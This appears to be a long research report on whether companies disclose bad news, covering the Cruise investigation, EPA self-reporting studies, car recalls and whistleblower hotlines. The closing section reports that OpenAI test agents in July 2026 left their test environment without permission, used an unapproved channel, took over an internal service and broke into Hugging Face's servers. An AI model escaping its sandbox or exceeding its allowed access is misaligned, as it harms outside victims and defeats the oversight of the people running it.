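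The firm had unlimited access to Cruise's employees and documents, but it did not interview any regulators. It also could not interview some witnesses, including four contractors who were at the scene and two remote operators, one of whom had reportedly seen and heard the car bump. Some of them declined to talk or did not respond after Cruise laid off staff. The firm considered the missing interviews not essential, although these witnesses were among the best placed to explain what Cruise could have learned on the first night.

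The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the Quinn report quotes Cruise's internal messages at length but includes nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about its contacts with Cruise. Readers learn that GM urged Cruise to be more complete in its third report, but not who at GM did so or when GM first knew about the dragging. GM, which owned about 79% of Cruise's holding company, may have corrected Cruise as soon as it learned the facts or waited until the DMV forced the issue. The Quinn report places most of the blame on Cruise executives, many of whom had already left, which was convenient for GM.

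Cruise deserves some credit for publishing the report, but twelve days before the report's date, a CPUC judge had ordered the company to attach a copy to its settlement motion. Smith also criticized the heavy redactions in Exponent's technical appendix, which hide even the number of exterior camera views the car can record.

An outsider reading a company-commissioned investigation should therefore trust its damaging evidence more than its favorable conclusions. The damaging messages are persuasive because the clients had good reason to want them hidden. A finding that intent was not established is much weaker evidence, since a firm working for the company might well reach it even if someone had meant to mislead. Before such an inquiry begins, outsiders can ask who the clients are, whether the owner's conduct is within its scope, and who decides what to publish.

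### Intent and effect

The evidence on whether Cruise meant to mislead differs by audience. Cruise's leaders knew that the account they gave reporters was incomplete, discussed changing it and chose not to. Smith concluded that Cruise at some point began misleading the public intentionally, and the record supports him. He also thought the law firm had softened its conclusion about whether this was intentional.

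Cruise's intent toward regulators seems to have changed during the day. Estrada asked for a shortened video in the early hours of October 3, but the request came before Cruise is known to have discovered the dragging, so it is poor evidence of a plan to hide it. The preparations for the NHTSA meeting suggest that staff expected the dragging to come up. After the meetings, however, several of them knew or suspected that regulators had missed it and decided not to correct the misunderstanding, even if nobody had planned to deceive.

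On the written report, Cruise's criminal admission is stronger evidence than the law firm's finding. Both could be true, because a company can intend to "influence" an investigation without intending to deceive. Cruise also made the admission as part of a deal that avoided a trial, and the prosecutors' announcement did not name an employee who had that intent.

Luu thought Cruise's conduct was normal for a technology company, and probably more open than that of most large ones. Luu based this on an impression rather than a count of cases, but if it is right, outsiders should expect similar behavior from software companies with no record of scandal.

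Intent matters for predicting what a company will do next, since better procedures can fix poor coordination but not a willingness to mislead. Cruise's intent made less difference to the people sharing the road with its cars. On October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had fixed the fault. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify it. The DMV could have ordered the cars off the road, but it did not yet know it had a reason to, and they kept driving in California for another three weeks.

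## Which plants report their own violations: studies of US industrial facilities

Since the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations, and its files show which plants did so. These files offer a better chance to learn how often companies volunteer bad news and which kinds of company do it, because four famous companies are too few to show either. Jodi Short, a legal scholar, and Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School have used the files to compare plants that reported their own violations with plants that did not.

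### How the Audit Policy rewards confession

The program, known as the Audit Policy, began with EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995). An environmental penalty usually has one part that recovers what the company gained by breaking the rules and a punitive part based on how serious the violation was. EPA waives the punitive part if the company found the violation through its own systematic checks and meets eight other conditions. A company that meets only those eight still gets 75% off the punitive part. In either case, EPA generally does not recommend criminal prosecution.

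Several of the conditions resemble the measures of candor. EPA now gives a company 21 days to report in writing, up from 10. The period starts when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so a company can't gain time by keeping its lawyers uninformed. Under a similar rule, Cruise's reporting period might have started when the contractor saw blood on the road.

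The company must also disclose the violation before anyone forces it to. It gets no discount if an inspection has begun, an outsider has filed a complaint, an employee has told EPA, or a regulator was about to find the problem anyway. It also gets none for violations found through legally required monitoring, such as emissions monitoring. The policy therefore mostly rewards companies for revealing violations that outsiders would probably have missed, at least for a while.

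More than 10,000 companies and other organizations have used the policy since 1995 to report violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to the National Law Review. EPA also records inspections, violations and enforcement actions at plants that never report their own violations, which gives researchers a comparison group that studies of famous scandals lack. But, as in Dye's model, outsiders can't distinguish a plant that hides a violation from one that has none to report.

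### Who confesses

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel built a data set on the Audit Policy to study how enforcement affects whether plants report their own violations. Plants were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or targeted them for extra scrutiny. They were also more likely to do so if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed.

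An example shows why scrutiny might have this effect. Suppose a violation carries a punitive fine of $100,000, and confessing cuts it by 75%. A plant that confesses pays $25,000, while one that stays silent pays $100,000 if inspectors find the violation and nothing if they don't. Silence is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below 25%. If a recent inspection convinces managers that this chance is 40% rather than 10%, confessing becomes cheaper. Doubling the fine would not change their decision, because it would double the expected cost of both options.

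Real managers also have to consider repairs, embarrassment and the risk of attracting more inspectors. Still, many evidently think about the chance that inspectors will find violations. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey that EPA cited, more than 90% of the companies that conducted environmental audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did.

Recently inspected plants may report more violations partly because they have more to report, since regulators often return to plants where they have found violations. An inspection can also prompt managers to check equipment they had been ignoring, so a plant that was already willing to report problems may find more of them. Anyone who sees a plant report itself a month after an inspection should therefore attribute the report partly to the inspection.

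Formal punishment does not always encourage confession. Of the more than 2,500 public companies that Pfarrer and colleagues studied over eight years, 170 voluntarily restated their earnings to disclose past wrongdoing. Companies were more likely to do this under informal pressure from others in their industry, and *less* likely to do it in response to formal regulatory sanctions. This may differ from the pollution data because companies that restate their earnings are not guaranteed a reduced penalty and may face shareholder lawsuits.

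### What they confess

Most of the violations that plants report themselves are fairly minor. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that cases under the Audit Policy were more likely than other cases to involve reporting violations rather than emissions, and they judged the self-reported violations relatively insignificant. In the National Law Review's breakdown, about 55% of violations fell under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires plants to tell emergency planners and the public about hazardous chemicals. A missing form can matter a great deal if there is a fire, but it is still much easier to admit to than poisoning a river.

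Some companies reported more serious violations, such as shipping hazardous waste to unauthorized sites and failing to install legally required air pollution controls. However, EPA excludes repeat violations and any violation that caused serious actual harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger.

Violations that cause serious harm don't qualify for the discount, so companies lose their main reason to confess in the cases that matter most for this report. Without the discount, the plant in the example would pay $100,000 whether it confessed or was caught, so staying silent would cost less on average unless discovery was certain. Other laws may still require an immediate report, and a large explosion is hard to hide, so companies do not necessarily behave worse after a disaster. But their incentives are so different that a plant's record of reporting paperwork violations is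 weak evidence of what it would do after a fatal accident.

### Who keeps a promise to police itself

A company that reports a violation under the Audit Policy must also take steps to prevent another, and the full discount requires a systematic way of finding problems. Short and Toffel treat self-reporting a violation as a commitment to keep monitoring the plant. This reading is slightly generous, because a company can get the 75% discount without having found the violation through a systematic check.

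Their 2010 paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when such commitments lead to real changes. It covered US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, as were those that had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

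Surveillance helps while threats hurt, although both put pressure on a company. The reason may be partly that they apply pressure at different times. If EPA warns that it will penalize any plant in an industry that fails to come forward, a plant may promise regular audits only to escape the penalty. Once it has made the promise, it no longer has that reason to act. Surveillance continues after the promise, so a plant that drops its audits still has to worry about what inspectors will find.

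Short and Toffel argue that explicit threats can undermine a company's own willingness to obey the law. The example suggests that threats might instead draw reluctant companies into the program without making any company more reluctant. A study that observes companies without assigning them to different treatments will struggle to separate these explanations. The difference may not matter much to someone deciding how much to trust a promise, because under either explanation a promise made under threat is weaker evidence than one a company volunteered.

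The finding is compatible with *Coerced Confessions*, because enforcement can persuade a company to report a violation without persuading it to run an honest audit program for the next five years. Boeing's 2021 compliance program may be an example of a promise made under threat and then poorly monitored.

### Whether plants improve after confessing

If self-reporting is a good sign, plants that report their own violations should do better afterwards than similar plants that don't. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) tested this in a working paper that explicitly treated self-reporting as a signal. It argued that self-reporting demands more of a company than most environmental pledges, because the company has to run an internal audit system and tell a regulator that it broke the law. By comparison, a company could join WasteWise, an EPA recycling and waste program, by filling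 in a short online form. A badly run plant might not want to draw attention to itself by reporting a violation.

The researchers matched each self-reporting plant with non-reporting plants in the same industry that had exactly the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The sample contained 19,986 plants, of which 688 had self-reported. The researchers followed the plants from two years before the self-report to five years after it and compared how much each group changed.

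The main measure was the number of "one-time releases," which are toxic chemicals that escape or need disposal because of something outside normal production, such as a ruptured tank. This test could include only plants that had to report to EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, a national database of toxic emissions. Releases were a more useful measure than violations because a plant that inspectors visit less often tends to have fewer recorded violations even if nothing has improved.

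Plants that confessed went on to have about 20% fewer of these releases than the comparison suggested they would otherwise have had. They had averaged 1.7 a year beforehand, so the reduction was about one release every three years. The results differed by compliance record. A clean record here means that regulators had not cited the plant for a violation or taken enforcement action against it in the year of the confession or the two years before:

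| Plants that confessed | Change in one-time releases | Change in Clean Air Act inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one recent citation | 7% fewer, easily explained by chance | No detectable change |

The evidence for a real difference between the two groups is suggestive, and weaker than the table makes it look. The study could not rule out a modest improvement at plants with recent citations. If self-reporting had the same effect on both groups, chance alone would produce a gap in releases at least this large about 6% of the time. The figure is about 9% when the measure is whether a plant had any release at all.

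The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), reached the broader conclusion that companies that confessed and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Its summary does not limit this finding to plants with clean records. Both versions found that confession was a favorable sign on average. The restriction to clean plants is less certain, although the 2010 finding about poor compliers gives some reason to keep it. A sensible regulator would treat a confession from a plant with a clean record as good news, but would want more evidence from a plant with several recent violations.

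EPA staff disagreed about how to interpret a self-report. One inspector told the researchers that she would be less suspicious of a plant that reported itself. Another said a facility that "makes a mistake in one area" was probably making mistakes elsewhere, and a former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to treat self-reports as a "red flag." In practice, inspectors reduced their scrutiny of self-reporting plants with clean records. The working paper also found the clearest improvement at those plants.

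Plants chose whether to report their own violations, and matching can't fully correct for that choice. Suppose a plant hires a careful environmental manager, who reports an old violation and also replaces a corroded tank. The report would then predict fewer spills without having caused the improvement. This is a serious problem for a regulator who hopes that pushing other plants to report violations will make them safer, but not for someone who only wants to predict behavior, because the report would still be a sign that a careful manager had arrived.

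Plants report their own releases to the database, so a plant that stopped reporting spills would appear to have improved. Better audits would probably increase reported spills by finding ones a plant had previously overlooked, so the true improvement could be larger than the recorded improvement. Fewer spills are evidence of better management, but they don't directly show that the same managers would be candid after a disaster.

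### Responsible Care: commitments without sanctions

Companies that use the Audit Policy have to admit a violation, but those in Responsible Care, a program the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989, mainly had to make a promise. The industry badly needed public support. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, had hurt every chemical company's reputation.

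All members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste and releases, for instance, but let each company decide by how much. AI developers similarly set their own thresholds in safety frameworks. Each company graded its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

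In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used the toxic-emissions database to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care, and because these were mostly large, they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

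Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. This makes sense if a dirty company has more to gain from looking responsible, like Farrell and Rabin's worker who claims high ability whether or not it is true. Members reduced their relative emissions no faster than other companies, and more slowly in the main comparison. After 1990 the rest of the industry sped up while members continued at roughly their old pace. One explanation King and Lenox offered is that membership shielded companies from public pressure, which then fell on everyone else.

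The study's finding that members did worse is tentative. It was no longer statistically significant after controlling for each company's fixed characteristics, partly because that method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the study. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions also fell by nearly half over the period, so members were improving too. The safer conclusion is that joining did not make a company clean up faster.

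King and Lenox also raised the possibility that members reported their emissions more cautiously or accurately than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. If so, some of the apparent polluters were the more honest companies. The study measured emissions and didn't separately test honesty, so it can't show whether members were more or less candid than other companies. It does show that signing the codes was a poor guide to environmental performance. Toffel and Short cite a review of other voluntary programs by Darnall and Sides, which found that participants improved no more than non-participants.

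King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees credited with making US nuclear plants much safer. The institute had the support of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, which the commission could then inspect itself, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the threat of enforcement may not account for the whole difference between the two programs.

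The chemical industry later took some steps in this direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that an industry representative responded to the findings by saying that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that the program now included mandatory security measures with third-party verification.

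## Reputation, press coverage and internal warnings: studies of recalls and company hotlines

Car recalls are a closer stand-in for serious incidents than plants' self-reports to the EPA. Those reports mostly concern paperwork violations, whereas a carmaker that recalls a model is often admitting that the car could kill someone. Astvansh, Wang and Shi, in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, counted 2,501 US car recalls between June 2009 and December 2020. Carmakers began 85% of them voluntarily, meaning before the federal regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation. Researchers can therefore use recalls to study what prompts companies to disclose a problem and how soon they do so.

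### What a good reputation puts at risk

Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, studied US car recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that highly reputed makers suffered a larger market penalty after a recall. The results favored the prediction that buyers punish a respected maker more because they had expected better, over the rival prediction that they forgive it because reputations change slowly. The penalty was milder if customers had few equally reputed makers to switch to, or if the maker had a focused, specialist identity.

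*Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) cites an estimate that a recall reduces a company's market value by twelve times the recall's direct costs. Jovanovic himself estimates that reputation made up about 8.3% of the value of companies making transportation equipment between 1978 and 2007. In his model every defect becomes public, so a company can protect its reputation only by working harder to prevent defects. Real companies can also try to hide defects, so a valuable reputation gives them a reason both to prevent defects and to conceal the ones that occur.

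Whether a larger recall penalty makes silence more tempting depends on what happens to a company that gets caught. As with the plants, silence is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below the cost of announcing divided by the cost of getting caught. The figures below are invented:

| Carmaker | Cost of announcing | Cost if caught hiding it | Silence is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below |
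|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reputation | $100 million | $200 million | 50% |
| High reputation, same extra penalty for hiding | $300 million | $400 million | 75% |
| High reputation, triple the extra penalty for hiding | $300 million | $600 million | 50% |

Reputation makes hiding more attractive in the second row but not in the third. Rhee and Haunschild measured the penalty for recalls and did not measure candor, so their result can't show which row is more accurate.

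A follow-up study, *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?* (Rhee, 2009), looked at how often carmakers had recalls over the same period. Makers with middling reputations did worst, while those with very good or very poor ones did better. Rhee argues that makers at both extremes had stronger motives to learn from their mistakes. But, as with plants that report their own spills, a maker that kept quiet about defects would also appear to have improved.

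Rhee also describes how a good reputation could delay disclosure even when managers don't intend to hide anything. Managers tend to credit successes to their own skill and blame failures on bad luck, and those at a respected company may find it especially easy to dismiss a defect as a fluke. Customers would still hear about the defect late, but the cause would be poor monitoring rather than a lack of candor.

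### How long companies take

Meike Eilert, Satish Jayachandran and colleagues studied how long carmakers took to issue recalls. More reputable brands recalled faulty cars faster and did more to compensate customers, according to Vath (2017), in *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*. This finding is better evidence about candor than the market penalties are, and it suggests a good reputation is, on average, a mildly favorable sign. Stock market penalties also grew the longer companies delayed, which may partly explain why reputable brands acted faster. There are exceptions, such as Johnson & Johnson, which secretly bought defective Motrin.

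The study also found, to the researchers' surprise, that companies took longer to recall cars with more severe problems. Jayachandran suggested two reasons. One is that nobody wants to admit to a serious problem, so news of it spreads poorly inside the company. The other is that engineers need more time to find the cause of a serious defect and confirm the fix. The first reason is a failure of candor, but the second might apply to any careful company. Such a company could shorten the delay by warning customers before it had a repair ready, as the measure of time requires.

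To separate these explanations, researchers need to know when the company first learned of the defect. The FDA has that date for medical products. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) used FDA data on 4,271 recalls by 92 listed companies from 2002 to 2013. It measured how many days companies took to start a recall after learning of a defect, and compared each company with itself as its board changed.

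When the share of women on a board rose by one standard deviation, the company recalled products with the most dangerous defects 16 days sooner, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*. The company also made 30% more recalls for the least serious defects, or about three more over the study period. Companies can more easily avoid those recalls, so the increase may reflect stricter rule-following.

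Boards with women on them announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than all-male boards, a 35% reduction, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. Those figures imply about 52 days instead of about 80. *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020) reports that one woman on a board made no difference to these recalls, but two or more did.

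Comparing each company with itself controls for permanent differences between companies, but not for other changes that happened at the same time, such as a new chief executive who both appointed women and tightened safety procedures. The researchers ran several further checks for this kind of problem. Even if the effect is real, board composition is only a modest clue for an outsider, because a company can change its board for appearance's sake, and directors without power or information can do little, as at Theranos. Every company in the study eventually announced a recall, so the study is better evidence about delay than about permanent concealment.

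### Recalls that arrive together

Companies can also time a recall to attract less attention. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Ujjal Mukherjee, George Ball and colleagues examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years. Using a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, they classified 73% of the recalls as belonging to clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without a recall announcement and lasted 34 days, with an average of 7.6 recalls following the first.

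Companies had a financial reason to wait for another company to announce a recall first. The stock market penalty for the first recall in a cluster was up to 67% larger than for those that followed. The first company lost more when the quiet period before the cluster was longer, and later companies were less protected the more time had passed since the first recall.

This pattern fits companies holding back bad news until a competitor provides cover, but doesn't prove it. A follower may have been about to announce anyway, or may have hurried its decision to use that cover, which would get the news to drivers sooner. Several makers may also have bought the same faulty part. To show that a company waited, an investigator would need to know when it had enough information to act.

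Wowak, who also worked on this study, said that NHTSA does not require carmakers to report the date they became aware of a defect. According to the University of Notre Dame, the researchers think such a requirement would discourage waiting. Researchers can extract dates from recall filings, but they have to rely on the carmaker's own account of the events behind the recall.

Clustering is probably a poor guide to how companies behave after disasters. A company can draw less attention to a faulty seat belt by recalling it in a month with many other recalls, but Boeing could not have hidden a crash that way. The result may apply better before a disaster, when a company knows about a dangerous defect that has not yet hurt anyone.

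### What press coverage does

Astvansh and colleagues tested whether news stories about car safety prompt carmakers to issue voluntary recalls. Their sample covered 22 brands that account for 95% of US passenger-car sales. For each brand, they compared the number of news stories about the safety of its cars each month with the number of cars it voluntarily recalled the next month, relative to recent sales.

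An increase in press coverage from one story a month, which is fairly quiet, to nine, which is fairly busy, raised voluntary recalls by 75% of their average. Coverage had no detectable effect on involuntary recalls, as one would expect if it works by changing managers' choices. It probably influences managers in much the same way as a plant inspection does.

Bad cars cause both news stories and recalls, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of coverage. To do so, the researchers used coverage of environmental, social and governance problems at similar carmakers. Reporters investigating one carmaker tend to look at its rivals too, so some of a company's coverage has nothing to do with its own cars. The method works only if the rivals' troubles affect the company's recalls solely through press coverage. Shared suppliers make that assumption doubtful, since one faulty airbag can cause trouble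 at several carmakers.

The study also used a second statistical method that does not need the assumption. It again found that coverage increased recalls, but the estimate was only about a fifth as large. By that estimate, going from one story to nine would increase recalls by about 14% of their average. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

The increase from one to nine stories went with a 76% rise in recalls when the stories were strongly negative, but with a 41% fall when they were barely negative. Stories mainly about sales and profits also went with fewer recalls, though the evidence is weak. The researchers suggest that such stories may remind managers what a recall would cost.

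A good reputation seemed to protect companies from some of this pressure. Using car ratings from *U.S. News & World Report*, the researchers found that the same increase in stories raised recalls by 87% of the average at lower-rated brands and 71% at higher-rated ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the model also included the tone of the coverage, which meant dropping months without stories. A weaker response at reputable brands is compatible with the finding that they recall faster, because a company can be quicker on average and still respond less to each additional story.

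The effect appeared only for defects that could threaten life, so it may apply to serious incidents. However, 92% of the voluntary recalls were for such defects, which left few minor recalls to compare, and "severe" included many defects that carmakers handle routinely. A company facing a ruinous scandal may respond to reporters differently. A recall that follows critical stories is also not fully unprompted in the sense used for candor, even if the company acts before the regulator. Press scrutiny therefore predicts that the public will hear about a defect, but it is weaker evidence that the company would have volunteered the information.

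Press stories that appear before a recall can push a company to act, but the prospect of bad publicity about the recall itself can encourage delay. *Before It's Too Late* models a manufacturer that decides how hard to investigate a possible defect and when to announce a recall, and tests the model on car-industry data. The company is more likely to consider delaying when news of the recall would hurt sales more, and when the product earns high margins relative to the cost of recalling it.

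In the model, a company that would consider delaying also investigates less, and it investigates even less when the defect is more likely to require a recall. Such a company avoids learning what it would have to disclose. Outsiders who want to predict candor therefore need to know whether a company looks for its own problems, and its employees are often the first to know.

### Testing whether a hotline works

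Many companies have a hotline that employees can use to report misconduct by phone, website or email. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed US companies to provide a way to submit accounting concerns anonymously, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from the fact that a company has a hotline. To test whether companies would respond, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School sent four inquiries to each of nearly 250 companies, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination (*Paper Versus Practice*, 2020). Each inquiry described possible misconduct and asked what to do.

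One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond in good time. The great majority did answer, which is evidence against the most cynical view of hotlines.

An earlier version of the study, Soltes's *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), examined which companies had worse hotlines. It found that 13% explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, for instance by encouraging callers to identify themselves. Companies were more likely to do this if they had many recent regulatory violations or other characteristics that predicted weak internal controls. Companies with predicted weaknesses were also more likely to tell the person asking about bribery to go ahead, without requesting more information. Overall, though, company characteristics explained fairly little about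 how companies responded.

Discouraging anonymous reports is an ambiguous sign, because named reports are easier to follow up. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment with 83 experienced members of corporate audit committees, which found that members could fail to investigate anonymous allegations sufficiently. A company might ask for names to help its investigators or to frighten its critics, and a caller can't easily tell which.

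A prompt answer also doesn't guarantee a proper investigation. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home-security company whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year but where nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years pointed to one theft scheme that cost the company over $100,000, and the manager thought following up the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. At the bank Wells Fargo, officers did not act on numerous hotline reports that staff were creating fraudulent customer accounts.

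Soltes also reports that 83% of people who took allegations to the SEC's whistleblower program had first raised them inside their company. This suggests that when a regulator hears from an employee, the company has often had an earlier chance to act. The figure does not measure how often companies ignore complaints, because employees whose employers fixed the problem had little reason to contact the SEC.

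Hotline tests are especially useful evidence because an outsider can run them before anything goes wrong. Soltes recommends that prosecutors have investigators call a company's hotline before deciding how much credit its compliance program deserves. A broken hotline should count against a company more than a working one counts in its favor, since even an evasive company can keep a phone line running cheaply. Neither result shows what the company would tell the public after a disaster.

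### Why many complaints can be a good sign

A company with a working hotline may receive thousands of reports, and managers often find this alarming. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many executive teams aimed for zero reports (*Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, 2018). But the number of reports depends on both how many problems a company has and how willing employees are to report them. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its employees report 60% of them, while another has 150 problems and its employees report 20%. The first receives 60 reports and the second receives 30, so the company with more problems appears to have fewer.

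Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested whether the number of internal reports mainly reflects the number of problems at a company. NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems, gave them data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less when they did have them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the count mainly reflected the number of problems.

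Among over 900 companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in use of internal reporting systems was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% lower settlement payments. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Companies used their systems less if they gave shareholders less power over management or showed signs of manipulated earnings.

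Complaints to outsiders seem to mean something different from internal reports. Stubben and Welch cite research by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, who found that whistleblowing outside the company predicted more lawsuits and worse performance. In Stubben and Welch's own data, heavy internal reporting was not associated with more reports to regulators. One plausible explanation is that employees tell their managers when they expect a response and go outside the company when they have given up on getting one.

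Welch told Financial Advisor, in *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right*, that larger and more profitable companies have more resources to spend on governance, so some of the benefit may come from good management in general. The researchers controlled for related company characteristics, but they couldn't control for everything. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it had an interest in the result, though the researchers published the study in a peer-reviewed journal.

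The results also don't directly measure candor after a serious incident. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Fewer lawsuits may mean that managers fixed problems early, but a company that learns of a problem early also has more time to hide it. At Cruise, many people inside the company knew about the dragging, but the company did not clearly tell most regulators. Internal reporting gets the facts to people who could disclose them, but those people still have to choose to do so.

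An active reporting system exposes an evasive company to some risk. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see it as a digital paper trail that a court could demand in a lawsuit. More than 90% of the companies Soltes studied used an outside firm to run their hotlines, so that firm may hold a copy of a warning that the accused manager doesn't control. For an evasive company, a well-used hotline is therefore a riskier signal to send than an ethics code, although the outside firm still works for the company.

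Investors usually can't see how many reports a company receives, and publishing the numbers would help only if companies didn't manipulate them. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) describes how managers who dislike high counts have changed the hotline's phone number, ignored reports or retaliated against employees. If investors began to reward high counts, a company could encourage trivial complaints instead. An outsider would learn more from a sample of serious reports that showed when managers read them and what they did next.

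## OpenAI: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a leading frontier developer, had published safety frameworks, and two of its employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. The case therefore tests whether easily made public commitments and internal warnings predict candor. Smaller incidents also came to light over the next three months, so outsiders can compare how OpenAI behaved when others already knew about a problem and when they did not.

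The models were working as agents, able to use computers and take many steps without a person directing each one. Nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

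### What an outsider could see beforehand

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was online by late May 2026, described how staff would detect, investigate and report safety incidents, and listed employees' concerns as one way of detecting them. But it committed OpenAI to outside reporting only where a rule required it. Otherwise the company would consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable." A company could easily make that promise without intending to be candid, because it left the company free to decide whether to tell victims or the public.

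The framework also applied mainly to models that OpenAI had released, and to internal ones only "in some cases." OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older safety document, focused on severe harm, which it defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also publishes system cards with its major models, but the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research prototype that it never planned to release, so outsiders had no system card for it. Someone who studied all these documents in June 2026 would have learned a lot about OpenAI's tests but very little about whether the company would disclose an escape during one.

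OpenAI's past handling of bad news was more informative. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public. Its reasons, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, were that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. The public learned of the breach from the press about 15 months later.

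Many companies would have kept such a theft quiet, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it was unusually evasive. But the silence did reveal that OpenAI's rule was roughly that an incident without outside victims does not need an announcement. OpenAI reasoned similarly about at least one incident in 2026.

The terms OpenAI imposed on departing employees were a worse sign, because they made it very expensive for those employees to contradict the company's account of itself. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested equity, which might be worth millions of dollars, unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. The reversal was welcome, but it came only after the press had exposed the terms.

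OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* invites staff to report misconduct such as violations of security rules, but it also lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. As with a hotline, outsiders could see that the channel existed but not what executives did with the warnings they received.

### Who knew, and who was told

Most of what the public knows about events inside OpenAI comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, so much of this table rests on the company's own account:

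| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whom OpenAI told at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an unapproved message channel | Apparently nobody outside |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to a security test and let the test continue | Apparently nobody outside |
| July 5–6 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down | The software's developer, about the flaw |
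| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them | Nobody, since OpenAI had not noticed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible | Nobody, for the same reason |
| July 19 | An alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its own network | Nobody yet |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected that activity to the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
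| July 21 | OpenAI announced its role | The public |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and traced the problem back to early May | The public |
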